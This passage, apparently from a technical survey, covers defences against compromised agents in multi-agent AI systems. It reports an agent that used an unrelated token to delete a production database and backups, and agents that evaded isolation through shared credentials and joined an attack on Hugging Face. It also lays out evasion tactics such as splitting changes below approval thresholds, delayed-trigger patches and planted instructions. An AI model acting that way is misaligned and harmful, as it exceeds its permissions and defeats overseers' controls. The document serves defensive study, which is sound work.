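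That statement should therefore come from a program that records what the agents did, not from the proposer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built such a monitor, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the approver sees nothing unusual. The server company could show its approvers "this will permanently delete the only copy of the logs on 10 servers", with a link to the backup records so they can check the claim.

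In all these studies, people supervise one agent rather than a controller that chooses among several agents' proposals. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found that the 22 attack studies they examined closely also mostly tested single agents and gave less attention to interactions with people. It remains unclear whether a person would examine a proposal less carefully after learning that four agents had already approved it. Until someone tests this, the company could hide the agents' votes while the person decides.

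### Reserving approval for high-impact actions

Asking people to approve fewer actions should leave them more attention for the requests that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. In the server company, restarting a test machine could go ahead automatically, while deleting logs or changing the payment server would need approval.

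The proposer shouldn't decide which category applies, because a compromised one would call every action low-risk. A separate language model is a better choice, but it can also misclassify actions. Yan used Claude Sonnet 5 to classify tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated rules that each forbade one type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person lowered this only to 11%, because the classifier was confident in most of its mistakes. When Yan repeated the classification, five of ten difficult tools received different action labels. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The tests didn't include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

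Leaving the choice to each user also causes problems. Yan had another group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the system asked them about. Overall, this group's blocking rate for unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided case by case. The reason isn't clear, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-setting group, but the rules did not provide the expected protection. Users who are tired of prompts can also make their rules too broad. Anthropic found that many users had allowed every command that starts with Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

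The people responsible for a server are better placed to write the categories, since they know which data has a backup and which machines handle payments. Ordinary code can then check the exact action and target against their list, and require approval for anything not on it. A language model could still move an unusual action into a stricter category, as long as it can't move one into a looser category. A compromised agent that fooled the model would then gain no extra freedom, though it might tire the approvers with more approval requests.

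An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay below it. If only changes to 10 or more servers need approval, 23 proposals covering at most nine each could reach all 200 without triggering a request for approval. The code should therefore add up the servers affected by related actions over a day or longer and request approval once the total reaches 10.

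## Limiting how far an action spreads

A running total exposes a large change that an attacker has split into small ones, but approvers may still accept the change. The company therefore also needs controls that limit the damage from a harmful action after it is approved. It can cap the number of targets, slow the action down, carry it out in stages, delay its permanent effects, stop it partway or undo it.

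How much these controls help depends on whether anyone can undo an action's effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which presents a theory of agents whose instructions change partway through a task, sorts actions into four classes. The examples here come from the server company.

| Class | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a log | Nothing |
| Reversible | Changing a setting after saving the old value | Restoring the old value |
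| Compensable | Taking a customer's website offline for an hour | A refund, though the outage still happened |
| Irreversible | Publishing customers' private data | Nothing can undo it |

An agent that has taken a compensable action can't avoid the burden of making up for it. According to the paper, only changes to the tools can reduce that burden, for instance by adding an undo function or moving irreversible steps later in the task. The same command can therefore fall into different classes at different companies. Deleting a log, for example, is irreversible unless another copy exists.

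### Limits on size, speed and total loss

An attacker can get around a cap of 20 servers per action by submitting ten actions, so the company also needs a rate limit. If the controller can change at most 20 servers an hour and the company takes three hours to notice a problem, the attack reaches about 60 servers instead of 200. But the same limit means an urgent security patch for the whole fleet takes most of a day.

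*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes nested limits, starting with a sandbox around the agent's process, then restrictions on files and networks, then rate limits and a spending cap. It identifies the main difficulty as finding the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job.

Even when every agent stays within its own limit, their combined actions can exceed what the company can tolerate. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. Their company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure to loss in a day. When a supplier's price jumped, it made sense for every agent to buy immediately. Each order complied with its agent's limits, but the total exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount.

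Their alternative is a shared budget for losses that nobody can recover. Parkinson and colleagues' budget charges agents for holding permissions, whereas this one charges for each action's effect, in four steps:

1. **Identify the effect.** A trusted program works out the type of effect from the tool and the request. The agent can't label its own action, and an unrecognized effect gets the price of the most expensive type it might be.
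2. **Set the charge.** A pricing service estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. It charges the 95th percentile, an amount that the loss should exceed only 5% of the time.
3. **Reserve the charge.** The program reserves this amount in separate accounts for the agent, its workflow and the whole company. If any account would go over its budget, the program refuses the action or refers it to someone who can approve an exception.
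4. **Settle.** The program confirms the charge if the action goes ahead and cancels it otherwise.

In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the charge against the budget is 52% of the value to allow for worse outcomes. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, so 32 such orders use nearly all of the $250,000. Their average loss is 32 × $3,750 = $120,000, or 48% of the tolerance, which matches the simulated result. Losses stayed within the tolerance in every run with the budget.

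With 1,000 agents and no shared budget, exposure reached 48 times the tolerance. This follows from the set-up, which increased the fleet twentyfold but kept the tolerance the same. The comparison with a circuit breaker, which halts every agent once losses reach the tolerance, is more informative. It ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when it detected losses immediately, but at 2.2 times when it detected them 50 time steps late, which was as long as the rush of orders lasted.

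The shared budget also blocks legitimate work. It let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and later orders had to wait until the budget was available again. An attacker could use up the budget to stop everyone else. When one workflow misbehaved, giving it a smaller, separate budget raised another workflow's throughput from 48% to 89%.

The guarantee also depends on accurate charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance. When the event that caused the rush also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, 59% of runs exceeded it, although every account appeared to be within its budget. Such shared causes are realistic. In the AgentDojo records Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined, agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same type of external action.

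The server company's controller is a convenient place to keep such a tally, since every accepted proposal passes through it, but ordinary code has to calculate it. The company could then replace its count of affected servers with a weighted total, in which deleting the only copy of a log counts for more than restarting a test machine.

### Carrying out a change in waves

A change can fit within every limit and still be harmful. Staged execution applies it to a few targets, checks them, and continues only if they appear healthy. Suppose the controller installs a harmful patch on 2 servers, then 20, then the remaining 178, with a check after each of the first two waves. Each check independently catches the fault with probability 0.8. The patch reaches the second wave only if the first check misses it, and the third only if both checks do:

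**expected servers affected = 2 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.04 × 178 ≈ 13.1**

Installing the patch everywhere at once would affect all 200 servers. If the patch has a 0.3 chance of being selected and a 0.5 chance of passing the earlier checks, limiting its spread reduces the expected number of affected servers from 30 to about 2. However, the patch still reaches all 200 servers in 4% of the cases in which the controller starts installing it.

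Most of the benefit comes from the small first wave. Ten equal waves of 20 servers, with nine checks of the same quality, would affect 25 servers on average.

Like approvers who read the same log, however, the two checks may fail together, because they probably run the same tests. Suppose 10% of faults escape every check and each check still catches the others with probability 0.8. The expected number of servers affected is then

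**0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 13.1 ≈ 31.8**

Faults that no check can detect account for 20 of these 31.8 servers.

An attacker can deliberately put a fault into this group by delaying its effect. If the patch deletes logs only at midnight on Sunday, the servers pass both checks on Friday, and all 200 lose their logs at the same moment. Some of Rahman and colleagues' delayed attacks fired only on a later repetition, so a single test run can't reveal them. A longer pause between waves helps only if it outlasts the delay, which the attacker chooses.

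The trigger can also be a condition that the first two servers don't meet, such as the presence of payment software. The company should therefore include different types of servers in the early waves, and check what the patch changed as well as whether the servers still work. The agent that proposed the patch should not choose the first servers or report on their health.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

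Some actions, such as deleting a single database, can't be tried on a small scale first. The company can instead delay their permanent effect. A "soft delete" makes the data unavailable at once but erases it only after a waiting period, during which anyone with permission can restore it.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database in late April 2026 because a deletion had no such delay. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a single request deleted the database and the backups stored with it. In Crane's account, as reported in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's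 hosting provider. The newest backup PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

This incident shows why backups need separate authority, although it isn't a case of amplification in a multi-agent system, since it involved a single agent, no attacker and no controller choosing among proposals. One credential could delete both the data and the backups, so the backups gave no protection against misuse of that credential. The server company should keep its backups under an account that the controller can't use. The program that makes the backups should be able to add copies but not delete or overwrite them. Even a malicious deletion that passes every check would then leave a copy.

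Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only those users made through its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the programming interface (API) carried out every authorized request immediately, and that automated deployment scripts relied on this behavior. The difference had already affected another customer, whose volume was deleted on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

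Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API (Railway, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is also reassessing how narrowly it can limit access tokens' permissions. The delay gives people time to reverse a deletion but doesn't reduce what a stolen token can reach, so narrower permissions would also be useful.

A delay works only if someone notices the deletion in time, and people might not look for an old log within 48 hours. It also fails if the credential used to request the deletion can be used to end the waiting period early. For leaks of private data, the delay has to come before the message leaves the company, because the disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

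### Rolling back and stopping

Restoring an earlier version repairs the data but does not undo everything that agents did because of the faulty version. If a false log entry leads the controller to restart a server and refund a customer, correcting the entry reverses neither action.

Returning to an earlier point and rerunning the work can repeat external actions. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIRLOCK* using LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, whose "time travel" feature returns to a saved point and repeats every later step. In their tests, this prevented harmful actions after the alert but repeated 111 tasks and 25 external actions. If one of those actions had been a payment, the recipient might have been paid twice.

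An emergency stop may not reach work already under way. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the controls in seven frameworks and protocols. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an operator can ask an agent to cancel a task, but according to the documentation, "success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation request may ignore it.

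An emergency stop has to remove the access that made the harm possible as well as end the agents' current work, or the harm can resume. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

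### Tracing what a faulty output has reached

Stopping only the faulty agent may leave others running that have already read its output, while stopping every agent discards unaffected work. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to avoid both problems. It finds the tasks that a faulty output has influenced and blocks their actions while other work continues.

Airlock controls authority with a delegation tree, in which a delegated task can't have broader permissions than the task that delegated it, as in Muruaga's theorem. Tasks also have deadlines and quotas.

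A separate provenance graph records influence, which can cross from one branch of the tree to another. In the server company, the tree would show that the controller assigned a ticket to one agent. The graph would show that three other agents later read that agent's report. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock responds in three stages:

1. **Trace.** It marks every task that read the output, then every task that read something those tasks produced, and so on. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes that it used everything it received.
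2. **Block.** The default method, full quarantine, pauses every marked task and holds its outputs and pending actions. An alternative, the optimized cut, searches for the least disruptive set of blocks that separates the marked tasks from protected actions. It might leave an agent running and remove only its permission to control a device.
3. **Confirm and release.** The optimized cut may block more than necessary at first. It releases the extra blocks only after the affected machines have confirmed their blocks and Airlock has read their logs up to that point.

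The optimized cut also allows time for a block to take effect, 0.45 seconds by default, so it doesn't rely on a block to stop an action that could happen in 0.3 seconds.

Agents never hold the credentials for devices or other protected services. They send each action to an effect gateway, which checks for blocks again at the moment of execution. The gateway handles actions and new blocks one at a time, so an action either runs before a block and appears in the log, or comes after it and fails.

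### How well Airlock worked

In one test, a smart-home assistant read a faulty schedule before the alert arrived. An average of 13 wrong lamp commands followed when nobody intervened, and blocking the schedule at its source did not reduce that average. Across seven other workflows, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when a late alert arrived, so cancelling queued commands would have stopped almost none of them.

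The next table compares Airlock with the controls built into A2A and LangGraph. The LangGraph tests used a smaller set of workflows. "Work kept" is the median share of at-risk healthy work that finished without being repeated.

| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
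| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, time travel | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The medians overstate the difference between Airlock's two methods. In 48 matched runs from a related test, the optimized cut kept an average of only 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. The optimized cut had a clear advantage when faulty tasks spread at the highest rate tested, keeping 100% of the work compared with 54% for full quarantine. Full quarantine needs fewer than half as many control messages, so it is a reasonable default.

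These workflows used fixed programs instead of language models. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests in which language-model agents, some using GPT 6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5, prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. In every run with a false booking, the model that read it acted on it. With Airlock, no wrong lamp command or announcement followed the alert. When the false booking reached the main planner, full quarantine stopped an assistant from answering questions about the schedule, while the optimized cut let it answer five of six correctly.

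Keeping an agent running doesn't always preserve useful work, though. In the earlier smart-home test, the optimized cut also left the assistant running after a late alert, but none of its answers was correct because the faulty schedule was already in its memory.

Hand-offs between agents took 165 to 836 milliseconds with Airlock, compared with 7 to 50 with A2A. The time to complete a whole workflow differed by at most 8.5% in either direction, because hand-offs were a small part of the total.

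Scale was a bigger problem. In tests with 63 agents, the component that reads the logs fell far behind, and the delay exceeded 50 seconds in every run with the largest number of sites. Airlock could not confirm containment in any of the 22 runs, and only one run had no harmful actions after the alert. Airlock correctly reported that containment was uncertain and released no blocks early, but it couldn't stop actions whose origins it hadn't yet read from the logs. Zhan and colleagues put the limit of this version at roughly ten agents on three machines.

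### What an attacker could exploit

Airlock depends on an alert, and in the main tests the researchers supplied one that correctly identified the source. In a separate test, its own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but those faults broke a permission or time limit. A compromised agent that reports server 112 instead of server 12 breaks neither. When an alert identified only a later symptom, Airlock ranked the real source second in all 36 runs. Starting from its first choice still prevented harmful actions after the alert in 27 of those runs.

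Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents don't adapt to evade Airlock. Their tests cover corrupted data and agents that go beyond their tasks, but not agents that deliberately work against the containment system. Airlock can't reverse anything that happened before the alert, so an attacker with full control of an agent could have it behave normally until a single action does all the damage.

The attacker could also use the tracing to disrupt the company's work. In a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as affected. Airlock was only observing in that trial, but if a compromised agent sent its output to every other agent, a single alert might freeze most of the honest agents' work. Caps, small first waves and separately controlled backups don't depend on tracing an alert to its source, so the server company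 should set them up before relying on a system like Airlock.

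## One controller, several controllers or none

Caps, staged changes and backups limit the damage only if the attacker can't switch them off. In the cases so far, the attacker controlled one of the agents that make proposals. An attacker who takes over the controller doesn't need to get a proposal selected and can ignore any limit the controller itself enforces. The company could reduce this risk by running several controllers or none.

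### What one controller makes easier

When every accepted proposal passes through one controller, the company can check each action in one place, keep a single log and add up related changes. If four controllers each kept a separate running total, an attacker could change nine servers through each one, staying below the approval threshold of 10, and change 36 in all.

The drawback is that a failure or compromise of the controller affects everything it can reach. Yang and colleagues note that central control may make a system easier to observe while increasing the impact of a failure. *MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that debate before answering, includes tests in which the attacker controls the orchestrator. That attacker could easily make the system depart from its normal behavior, which is unsurprising, since the orchestrator runs the debate. An attacker may not need direct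 control. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) used a single planted instruction to compromise several agents in an orchestrated system and leak sensitive data, despite access controls on the data.

People often confuse three alternatives to a single controller. In the server company, they would work like this:

| Design | Who decides whether to restart server 12 | What one compromised decision-maker can do |
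|---|---|---|
| Replicate the controller | Four copies, each covering all 200 servers | Nothing alone, if every action needs three copies to agree |
| Divide its authority | The one controller responsible for that server | Anything permitted on its own 50 servers |
| Have no controller | The five agents, by exchanging messages | Cast one vote and try to mislead the others |

### How many copies it takes to agree

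Three copies of a controller can tolerate one that crashes, but not always one that sends false messages. Suppose controllers A, B and C must either all approve a restart or all refuse it. B sends A an approval, but C reports to A that B sent a refusal. Either B sent two different answers or C misreported B's answer, and A can't determine which. A fourth controller, D, can resolve this by reporting the answer it received from B, and the controllers that are working correctly can then follow the majority of the reports.

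Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give the general result, which dates from the early 1980s. A procedure that guarantees agreement among n participants, f of them Byzantine, exists if and only if

**n ≥ 3f + 1**

Tolerating one controller that sends false messages therefore takes four controllers in total, and tolerating two takes seven. The theorem assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that every controller can contact every other directly, and that the receiver can always identify the sender. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages, where f is the number of false senders to be tolerated.

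Changing these assumptions can change the number. If the controllers sign their messages, C can't misreport B's answer, because A can ask to see the signed original. An honest majority is then enough, provided there is still a known limit on delays. Without such a limit, a late message looks the same as a missing one, and the requirement for 3f + 1 returns even with signatures. Since f controllers may never answer, the others must be able to act after n − f have replied. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. At least one shared member must be honest, or the two groups could reach different decisions, so

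**n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f**

If one of four controllers is compromised, any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is not compromised. With three controllers, two groups of two may share only the compromised controller, which can tell one group to restart the server and the other to leave it alone.

This protection also blocks every action if a network fault splits the four controllers into two pairs, because neither pair can gather three votes until the connection returns.

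### Agreeing on a harmful action

The theorem guarantees that honest controllers make the same decision, which may still be a bad one. A controller counts as honest if it follows the procedure, even if everything it has read is false. If a compromised agent forges a log entry that all four copies read, they may all agree to wipe server 12. As with approvers who read the same log, adding copies would not help. Replication protects the company from a compromised controller but gives it very little protection from a compromised proposer.

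### When the copies are language models

Replication normally relies on copies of a program producing the same output from the same input, so a copy whose output differs must be faulty. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a copy that is working correctly can look faulty.

Suppose each of four copies independently chooses a restart with probability 0.7 and a patch with probability 0.3, and the system acts only when three copies agree. With no attacker, the system fails to act 26% of the time because the copies split two against two. If one copy is compromised and always votes for some other action, the other three must all agree, and the system fails to act 63% of the time.

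*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports similar failures in experiments where groups of agents had to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50, with no agent preferring any particular number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without an attacker ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Just telling the 14B agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered their rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

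Adding malicious agents mostly caused runs to time out and seldom led the group to a wrong number. But Berdoz and colleagues had told those agents to prevent agreement, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who wants a specific action. For the server company, this kind of attack would be more likely to delay a security patch than to install a harmful one.

Anand and Pappas found that agents running the small Llama 3.2 3B model often failed to agree even when fewer than a third of them were malicious. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that a language model will follow it. They then added ordinary code that discarded the highest and lowest numbers before each agent saw them. In one test, the code allowed for six malicious agents when there were actually zero, two or four. Agents with the filter agreed in every trial, while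 those without it agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials respectively.

The malicious agents in that test pushed towards the two ends of the scale, where the filter removes numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a lying agent that stays within the range of honest answers could evade the filter. The filter works only on numbers, so it can't be applied directly to written repair plans. Both studies used small models, and leading models may agree far more reliably.

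The company can avoid much of this difficulty by running the language model once, recording its choice, and replicating only the ordinary code that checks the choice against company policy. Working copies of that code will always agree. The attacker can still manipulate the one model that makes the choice, so the checks matter as much as they did with a single controller.

### Letting agents decide among themselves

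*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system with no leader. Several worker agents answer a question separately, and several evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. Each evaluator sends its scores to all the others. The evaluators then combine the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all their score lists, and select the answer with the best combined score. The design assumes signed messages, a known limit on delays, and an honest majority in each group.

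DecentLLMs selected the correct answer to 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park compared this with 64 for a leader whose answer needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for a leader whose answer needs a simple majority. They didn't run those two systems, but assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still get enough votes, so the comparison shows close to the worst that a leader could do.

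DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many agents were malicious. Systems with a leader took longer with each additional malicious leader because they had to start again. The comparison assumed the worst case, in which the malicious leaders came one after another.

Jo and Park added malicious evaluators to eight honest ones to find how many it took to make a bad answer win. The malicious evaluators gave that answer full marks and the rest zero. An honest worker's correct answer still won with six malicious evaluators, but the bad answer won with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The bad answer was easy to recognize because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. A more plausible wrong answer might have won with fewer malicious evaluators, because in the example that Jo and Park extended for this test, the evaluators gave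 one honest but wrong answer a higher combined score than two correct ones.

DecentLLMs selects answers but doesn't execute actions. Each evaluator sends the chosen answer to the user, who can see whether most of the answers match. Self-Anchored Consensus also has no controller, but it leaves each agent with its own answer. In the server company, something would have to count the agents' decisions before restarting a machine. If one program did this for all 200 servers, it would be a new central point of failure, although a much simpler one than a language model. The company could instead have each server verify that enough agents had signed a command before accepting it. An attacker who broke the check on one server would then gain control of only that server.

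The agents must also be unable to act before they agree. In *MADBench*, compromised agents sometimes sent different proposals to different agents. This weakened support for any single wrong answer but easily introduced several unauthorized actions. The system could return the correct answer and still carry out an unauthorized action.

### Compromising the component that governs agents

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker controls a trusted central component. The paper uses SAGA, a system that lets people control which agents may contact theirs. SAGA's central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents. Before one agent first contacts another, the Provider checks the second agent's contact policy and, if the policy allows the contact, supplies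 a one-time key.

The Provider controls access for every agent, and SAGA's original design assumes that it is honest. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks from inside it. These attacks don't test a selecting controller, because the Provider doesn't choose among proposals. A compromised Provider could let a forbidden agent make contact, or register a user without checking the person's identity, which makes that user's agents untraceable. It could also ignore an owner's request to shut out a dangerous agent and falsely report that the agent had been shut out.

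Running several copies of the Provider in the usual way would not stop these attacks. Raft, a common method of replication, needs only 2f + 1 copies to survive f crashes, but it assumes that no copy sends false messages. Laws and colleagues tested three defences and measured how many requests each could handle compared with the undefended system.

| Defence | How it works | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
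| Byzantine replication | More than two-thirds of the 3f + 1 copies must agree on each change | About 1% |
| Monitoring | A separate program compares requests with the resulting changes in the database | About 95% |
| Auditing | Users send test requests whose correct result they know | About 85% |

Byzantine replication is the only one of the three that prevents false results instead of detecting them afterwards. It is hard to judge from these tests how much it slows the system. The researchers used different database software for the replicated version, which may account for some of the slowdown, and they replicated only the database, so protecting the whole Provider could add more delay. The delay may be acceptable where requests are rare. In a scheduling task, contacting the replicated Provider took 2.45 seconds instead of 0.32, while the language models took 8.3 seconds.

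Extra copies don't protect private information, because each copy can read and leak the data it holds.

Auditing works only if the Provider can't tell a test from a real request. If a compromised Provider tampers with a share α of requests, and each batch contains m tests that would reveal the tampering, then

**P(a batch detects the attack) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ**

If the Provider tampers with 30% of requests (α = 0.3) and users run three useful tests every 15 seconds, each batch of tests has a 66% chance of detecting the tampering, and detection takes about 23 seconds on average. If the Provider tampers with only one request in 1,000, detection takes about 83 minutes. Other users' tests might never detect an attacker who tampers only with requests about one particular agent. The attacks in the experiments affected all users and agents, which made them easier to detect.

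Monitoring detected every attack in the same experiment after a short delay, but it needs records that the attacker can't alter. It also requires knowing the correct response. A policy can specify whether one agent may contact another, but not which of five repair plans is best. The server company could submit a forbidden proposal to check that its controller refuses it, but this test wouldn't detect a controller that always picks a permitted but inferior plan.

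### Dividing authority

Giving each controller a separate part of the company limits what a compromise can reach. Suppose each controller has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. If one controller manages all 200 servers, the expected number exposed in a year is 4. If four controllers manage 50 servers each, the expected number is still 4 (4 × 0.02 × 50). The chance that at least one controller is compromised rises from 2% to about 8%, but each compromise exposes 50 servers instead of 200. The controllers need separate credentials, and preferably different software, because otherwise one flaw could give the attacker all four.

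Laws and colleagues split the register among several Providers and use Byzantine replication only for the most sensitive agents. When one of the ten Providers was replicated, contacting a Provider took 0.63 seconds on average, about twice the original time. The server company could similarly require agreement among four controllers for the payment server and use a single controller for test machines.

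Splitting a fleet among several controllers makes some legitimate work harder, because every controller must act to patch the whole fleet. It also does not stop agents under different controllers from influencing one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had coordinated through shared messages. It is unclear whether a controller selected any of their actions, so the incident is evidence about shared messages rather than about controllers.

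### Comparing the layouts

A fair comparison would change the layout but keep the agents, tasks and permissions the same. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close, using four specialist agents based on GPT-4o. In the star layout, an orchestrator instructs each specialist. In the chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and in the mesh, all the agents communicate directly. The table shows how often each system completed a harmful task.

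| Layout | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous layout for browser tasks and the safest multi-agent layout for the other two task types, although there were only 44 desktop tasks and the star and chain results differed by just three tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that agents in the mesh refused more harmful browser tasks because they could see the whole request, while the orchestrator's specialists saw only small steps, such as a single click. Changing the layout therefore also changed what each agent knew. The attacker was a user making harmful requests, so the results may not apply to a compromised agent.

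*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* likewise found that centralized systems were not inherently safer than a single agent. Frameworks with the same basic layout had very different results, so knowing that a system is centralized reveals little about its safety.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulates a game that does include a compromised team member. Four defenders guided by language models protect an area from two or four intruders. In one team, a commander assigns every task. In another, the defenders bid for tasks and a fixed auction procedure resolves conflicts. A third team uses the same bids without the auction. When nobody lied, intruders got through in 32% of games against the commander's team, 15% against the auction team and 29% against the team without an auction.

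The comparison between the last two is the cleanest because only the auction differs. The commander's model had more authority than the auction team's models, since it could leave an intruder with no pursuer, while they could only lower an intruder's priority. When Ullah and colleagues gave the auction team's models more control over their bids, including the power to drop an intruder, intruders got through in 53% of games, compared with 32% for the commander. The auction team's original advantage may therefore have come as much from the limits on its models as from the lack of a commander.

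In another test, one defender falsely reported an intruder's position. The failure rate rose by 12 percentage points for the commander's team, 5 for the auction team and 3 for the team without an auction, but all three increases could be due to chance. Replacing the commander's cheap model with GPT-6.1 Sol had a clearer effect, reducing the number of games with false reports in which intruders got through from 22 to 4 out of 60.

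Limiting the defenders' radio range raised the commander's failure rate by 18 percentage points and left the auction team's almost unchanged. Defenders who lost contact with the rest of the auction team could keep working, but two or more were doing the same task in 27% of checks. Duplicated work does little harm when defenders are chasing an intruder, but if two halves of the server company lost contact and kept working, they might both refund the same customer.

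The lying defender was never the commander, so the experiment doesn't measure the main risk of central control, which is a compromised commander. In their survey, Yang and colleagues say that little research covers attacks on shared resources or on the control plane, the components that direct and monitor the agents. The one study they cite as direct evidence concerns agents that spread a blocking behavior to one another, not an attacker who takes over a controller.
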